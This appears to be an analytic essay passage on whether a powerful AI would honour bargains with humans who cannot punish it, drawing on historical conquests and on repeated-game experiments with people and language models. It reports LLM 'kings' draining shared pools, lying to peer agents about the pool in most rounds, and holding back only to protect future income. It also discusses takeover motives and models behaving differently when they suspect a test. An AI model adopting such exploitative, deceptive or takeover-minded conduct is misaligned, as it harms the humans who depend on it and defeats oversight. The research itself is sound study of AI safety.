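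These cases are not a random sample. They are famous partly because the agreements were unusual or the breaches were shocking, and a larger set might include many ordinary promises that governments kept. But remembered agreements also include too few cases in which the weaker people were destroyed, and this opposite bias may be stronger. Māori survived to bring claims and preserve their copies of the treaty, while peoples whom conquerors destroyed completely left few records of any promises made to them.

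Both the strong and the weak were also human. Japanese ministers had samurai cousins, British industrialists could marry into the aristocracy, and New Zealanders could come to see Māori losses as an injustice within their own country. Humans and AIs could not intermarry, and AIs might feel no sympathy for people who had lost their property. But AIs trained on human writing might have more in common with humans than some conquerors felt they had with the people they conquered.

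Human conquerors also needed people, including many from the groups they had defeated, to grow food, pay taxes and staff their armies. The British could not have run India without Indians. Even the settlers in New Zealand, who needed Māori less, had to raise families and recruit immigrants before they could occupy the land they took, whereas AIs could copy themselves.

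## Experiments in which one side cannot punish

The historical cases differ in so many ways that nobody can isolate the effect of losing the power to punish. In a laboratory, experimenters can change that power and keep the rest of the game the same.

### When both players can retaliate

Dal Bó's experiment is a useful baseline because either player could punish a breach by refusing to cooperate again. His 390 subjects, all undergraduates, played anonymously by computer and never met the same partner in a second match. After each round, a student rolled a four-sided die to decide whether the match would continue. Cooperation rose from 9 percent in single meetings to about 27 percent with an even chance of another round and 38 percent with a three-in-four chance. As subjects gained experience, cooperation in single meetings fell from 26 percent in the first match to 5 percent in the last,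 but it did not fall this way in the open-ended games.

Some of Dal Bó's subjects instead played exactly four rounds, so nobody could respond to what a partner did in the last one. They cooperated 11 percent of the time in that round, compared with 35 percent in the fourth round of games that had a three-in-four chance of continuing. Most of the cooperation therefore depended on the chance of another round, though some subjects cooperated without it.

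Dal Bó's partners had the same amount to gain from cooperating. In *Cooperation Under the Shadow of Inequality*, Bland, Bochet and colleagues (2023) tested 770 students in similar games, some of which gave one player more than the other for cooperating. A player who defected against a cooperator got 10 points and left the cooperator with 0, and mutual defection gave each player 3. By the formula for the grim strategy, a player who earns 9 points from cooperation needs a δ of at least 0.14 to keep cooperating, while one who earns 6 needs at least 0.57.

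| Points from mutual cooperation | Cooperation with a 10% chance of another round | Cooperation with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 9 | 40% | 70% |
| 9 and 6 | 12% | 32% |
| 6 and 6 | 11% | 34% |

The unequal pairs cooperated about as often as the pairs who got 6 points each, so inequality did no visible harm. The better-off player's larger gain did not help either, apparently because the pair could cooperate only if the worse-off player had enough reason to. A bargain could therefore work even if an AI gains far more from it than humans do, as long as humans gain enough. But these players had the same power to retaliate, so the experiment tests only how unequal gains affect cooperation.

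### Strong and weak punishers

In *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2010) varied the power to punish in groups of four. Each player received some money and decided how much to put into a public account. Contributions raised the group's total earnings, but each player earned more by keeping the money. Players then saw what the others had contributed and could pay to reduce one another's earnings. In two treatments, everyone could do equal damage for each unit spent. In the other four treatments, one player could do more damage per unit than the other three players.

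Nikiforakis and colleagues found that groups with one strong player cooperated as well as groups of equally powerful players with the same average power. The strong players contributed about as much as the weak ones, punished more and earned more. But in an earlier version of the paper, they reported that strong players contributed less, so the result is not firm evidence that strong players restrained themselves. In addition, the three weak players could still punish the strong one or stop contributing.

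Experiments with pairs are a cleaner test because a weak player has no allies. In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) had 120 people play a prisoner's dilemma for 50 rounds. The players were told only that it would last between 20 and 100 rounds. Mutual cooperation paid each player 1 unit a round, and mutual defection paid nothing. After each round, a player could spend 1 unit to punish the partner. This took 4 units from the partner if the punisher was strong, but only 1 if the punisher was weak. Everyone played once with a partner of the same strength and once with a partner of different strength.

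| | Cooperation with a weak partner | Cooperation with a strong partner |
|---|---|---|
| Weak players | 70% | 77% |
| Strong players | 78% | 84% |

Both types cooperated less when their partner was weak, as the theory suggests, but only by 6 or 7 percentage points, even though a weak partner's fine was a quarter as large. The difference was probably small because a weak player could still defect and deprive the partner of the gains from cooperation. In the earlier model, this means the AI's payoff under punishment (p) rose but stayed below its payoff from respecting the bargain (c). Weak players could also sit out a round, and did so in 19 percent of rounds with a strong partner and 12 percent with a weak one.

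Fines were a poor way to get cooperation. Players who had defected were most likely to switch to cooperation if their partner had cooperated, and punishing them as well brought no further benefit. Punishment sometimes provoked further defection or retaliation. Humans might therefore lose little influence over an AI by having only weak sanctions, provided they could still withhold something it wanted.

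### A player who can take everything

Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011), in *Bosses and Kings*, let one player in a group of four take whatever the others had left. Three "peasants" could each take up to $30 from the group's pool of $120, and the "king" then saw what they had taken and could empty the pool. Every $3 taken earned the taker $1, while every $3 left in the pool earned each of the four players 75 cents. The king therefore earned the most by taking everything, but this harmed the peasants more than it benefited him. If the peasants had taken nothing, emptying the pool would raise his earnings from $30 to $40 and reduce each of theirs from $30 to zero.

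The kings and peasants played only once, so the peasants could not respond. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), which adapts the experiment for language models, reports that 19 kings took an average of $18.16. The peasants always had to leave at least $30, so many kings must have taken less than they could. Fear of punishment can't explain that restraint, but concern for the other players might. That restraint was not enough to preserve the cooperation that people had managed in groups without a king.

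These experiments don't settle whether the prospect of future interaction restrains a party that its partner cannot hurt. Bone and colleagues' strong players expected to interact again, but they still had something to lose. The kings had nothing to lose, but their interactions did not continue. McBride and Skaperdas's students could eliminate a partner for good, and did so more often when they expected more rounds, but either partner could strike first.

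### Language models in repeated games

The first experiments with large language models paired equally powerful players. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play games of fixed length against each other and against simple human-like strategies. The models did particularly well in games that reward self-interest, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and less well in games that required coordination. This suggests that AIs and humans may struggle to settle on a good equilibrium when several are available, though OpenAI has long since replaced these models.

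In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) put language models into tournaments with classic strategies such as grim and varied the chance that a match would end after each round. They told the models this chance and asked them to maximise their scores. Each player scored 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a player who defected against a cooperator scored 5. Grim can sustain cooperation in this game if δ, the chance of another round, is at least 0.5, which holds in the first two rows of the table but not the third.

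| Chance that the match ends after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates | GPT-4o mini cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Google's Gemini behaved much as the theory predicts and almost stopped cooperating when too little future interaction remained. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated most when it had the least incentive to. GPT-4o mini's behaviour is more reassuring for humans who expect to lose the power to punish, because Gemini cooperated only while it benefited from doing so.

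However, Gemini did well in the tournament with a 75 percent chance of ending. After each early stage, Payne and Alloui-Cros gave the more successful players more copies in the next. Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, and GPT-4o mini died out. Companies that kept copying their most profitable agents might likewise eliminate those that cooperate unconditionally.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so the small differences in the table may be due to chance, but the collapse in Gemini's cooperation is too large for that. They also used relatively small, cheap models, which developers have since replaced. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation varies by developer and model generation, so a result for one model may not hold for its successor.

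### When one model is king

Borah comes closest to testing a party that others cannot punish. Four copies of the same model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to $120, but the pool disappears if they leave less than $12. The payoffs are the same as in the human experiment. In one version, all four copies have equal power. In another, one copy is a "boss" who moves last but can take no more than $30. In a third, one copy is a "king" who moves last and can take everything. In the final version, the king can also lie to the others about how much the pool contains.

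The peasants cannot fine or remove the king, but his future income gives him a strong reason for restraint. Suppose each peasant takes $15 a round. If the king also takes $15, he earns $20 and the pool refills. If he empties the pool instead, he earns $25 once and nothing afterwards. If he waits until the last round to empty it, he can earn $245 in total. This resembles Thompson's taxation model, in which an ASI spares people because it lives off what they produce.

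The table shows how many of five runs lasted all 12 rounds for the six models that Borah studied most closely.

| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Borah also tested five other models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1. Of these five, only Gemini 3.1 Flash preserved the pool in every run with a king, and its kings took just 15 percent of what the peasants left. None of the eleven models is still at the frontier. GPT-5, for example, is a generation behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

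Most of these kings took so much that they also hurt their own earnings. GPT-4o mini took an average of $72.60 in the first round, which usually ended the game at once. Yet when Borah asked the models directly whether to take as much as possible immediately or to earn more over several rounds, they chose the better strategy at least 92 percent of the time. Their behavior as kings therefore looks more like bad play than calculated theft, and a more capable model might avoid the mistake.

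The kings who played well may be more informative. In the runs of GPT-4o and o3 that Borah shows in detail, the king took little in the early rounds and a large share only in the last round. A party that held back only to protect its future income would behave the same way. If an AI spared humans for this reason, they would be safe only until it expected to need nothing more from them.

The peasants contributed to some of the collapses. GPT-5's peasants began to take more than a sustainable share in about the second round, and they often reasoned in writing that cooperation was futile under a king who could take everything. Like a declining power that starts a war, they took what they could while they still had the chance. They had good reason to distrust the kings, since those who could lie about the pool did so in 108 of 115 rounds.

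Borah also tested whether the models were just reproducing stories about greedy kings. Replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels did not meaningfully change the behavior of GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini, so the rules of the game probably mattered more than the names.

Being better at a game can have similar effects to being more powerful. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), language models play several repeated games in mixed groups, with the same rules for everyone. In a game about a shared resource, a single Claude agent among Llama agents earned 1 to 1.5 points more than they did, while a single Llama agent among Claude agents earned 0.7 to 0.9 points less. In a game that rewards avoiding the crowd, the single agent did better than the others whichever model it was, so skill does not explain everything. Even so, humans who kept the formal power to retaliate could lose out to an AI that played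 better.

### What the models bring to the game

Models given the power to punish may not use it as people do. In Nikiforakis and colleagues' account of earlier experiments, people tend to punish those who contribute less than average, and the offenders then contribute more. By contrast, models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tended to punish those who contributed most. Whether a model had been punished in one round also had almost no bearing on whether it punished others in the next. Adding punishment did not increase cooperation at any model size tested. An experiment with such models could not show whether losing the power to punish matters, because they did not use that power sensibly when they had it.

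Larger models were trained on a lot of text about the prisoner's dilemma, including advice to cooperate first and answer cheating in kind. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that their models did more than repeat this advice, because they faced unfamiliar opponents and matches of uncertain length, and their explanations referred to both. That is plausible, especially for Gemini. But a model can learn to reason about retaliation from people who have always had to fear it, and still behave differently when nobody can retaliate against it.

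Points in these games are also worth nothing to the model outside them. An experimenter could offer the model something it might want, as in the proposed deals with early AIs, but the model would have to believe the offer. The games also leave out the main attraction of a takeover, which is that an AI that seized the world's factories could keep running them. Borah's kings destroyed the pool by emptying it.

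A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would otherwise. It may also behave worse, because it sees the test as only a game. A model that empties an imaginary pool shared with its own copies might not steal from a human, just as people who bluff at poker don't necessarily cheat their business partners.

None of these experiments varies how much weak humans can punish a strong AI, and a brief search found no other that does. A direct test could use Dal Bó's payoffs, with humans and an AI earning 65 points each from cooperation and the AI earning 100 from cheating. Once humans stopped cooperating, the AI would get 35 points a round in one treatment and 80 in the other. If only the prospect of losing future cooperation restrained the AI, a higher chance of another round would make it more cooperative in the first treatment but never in the second. If the AI kept cooperating in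 the second, the experimenter would have to find out whether it did so because it cared about the humans, had learned a habit of cooperating, or had recognised the test.
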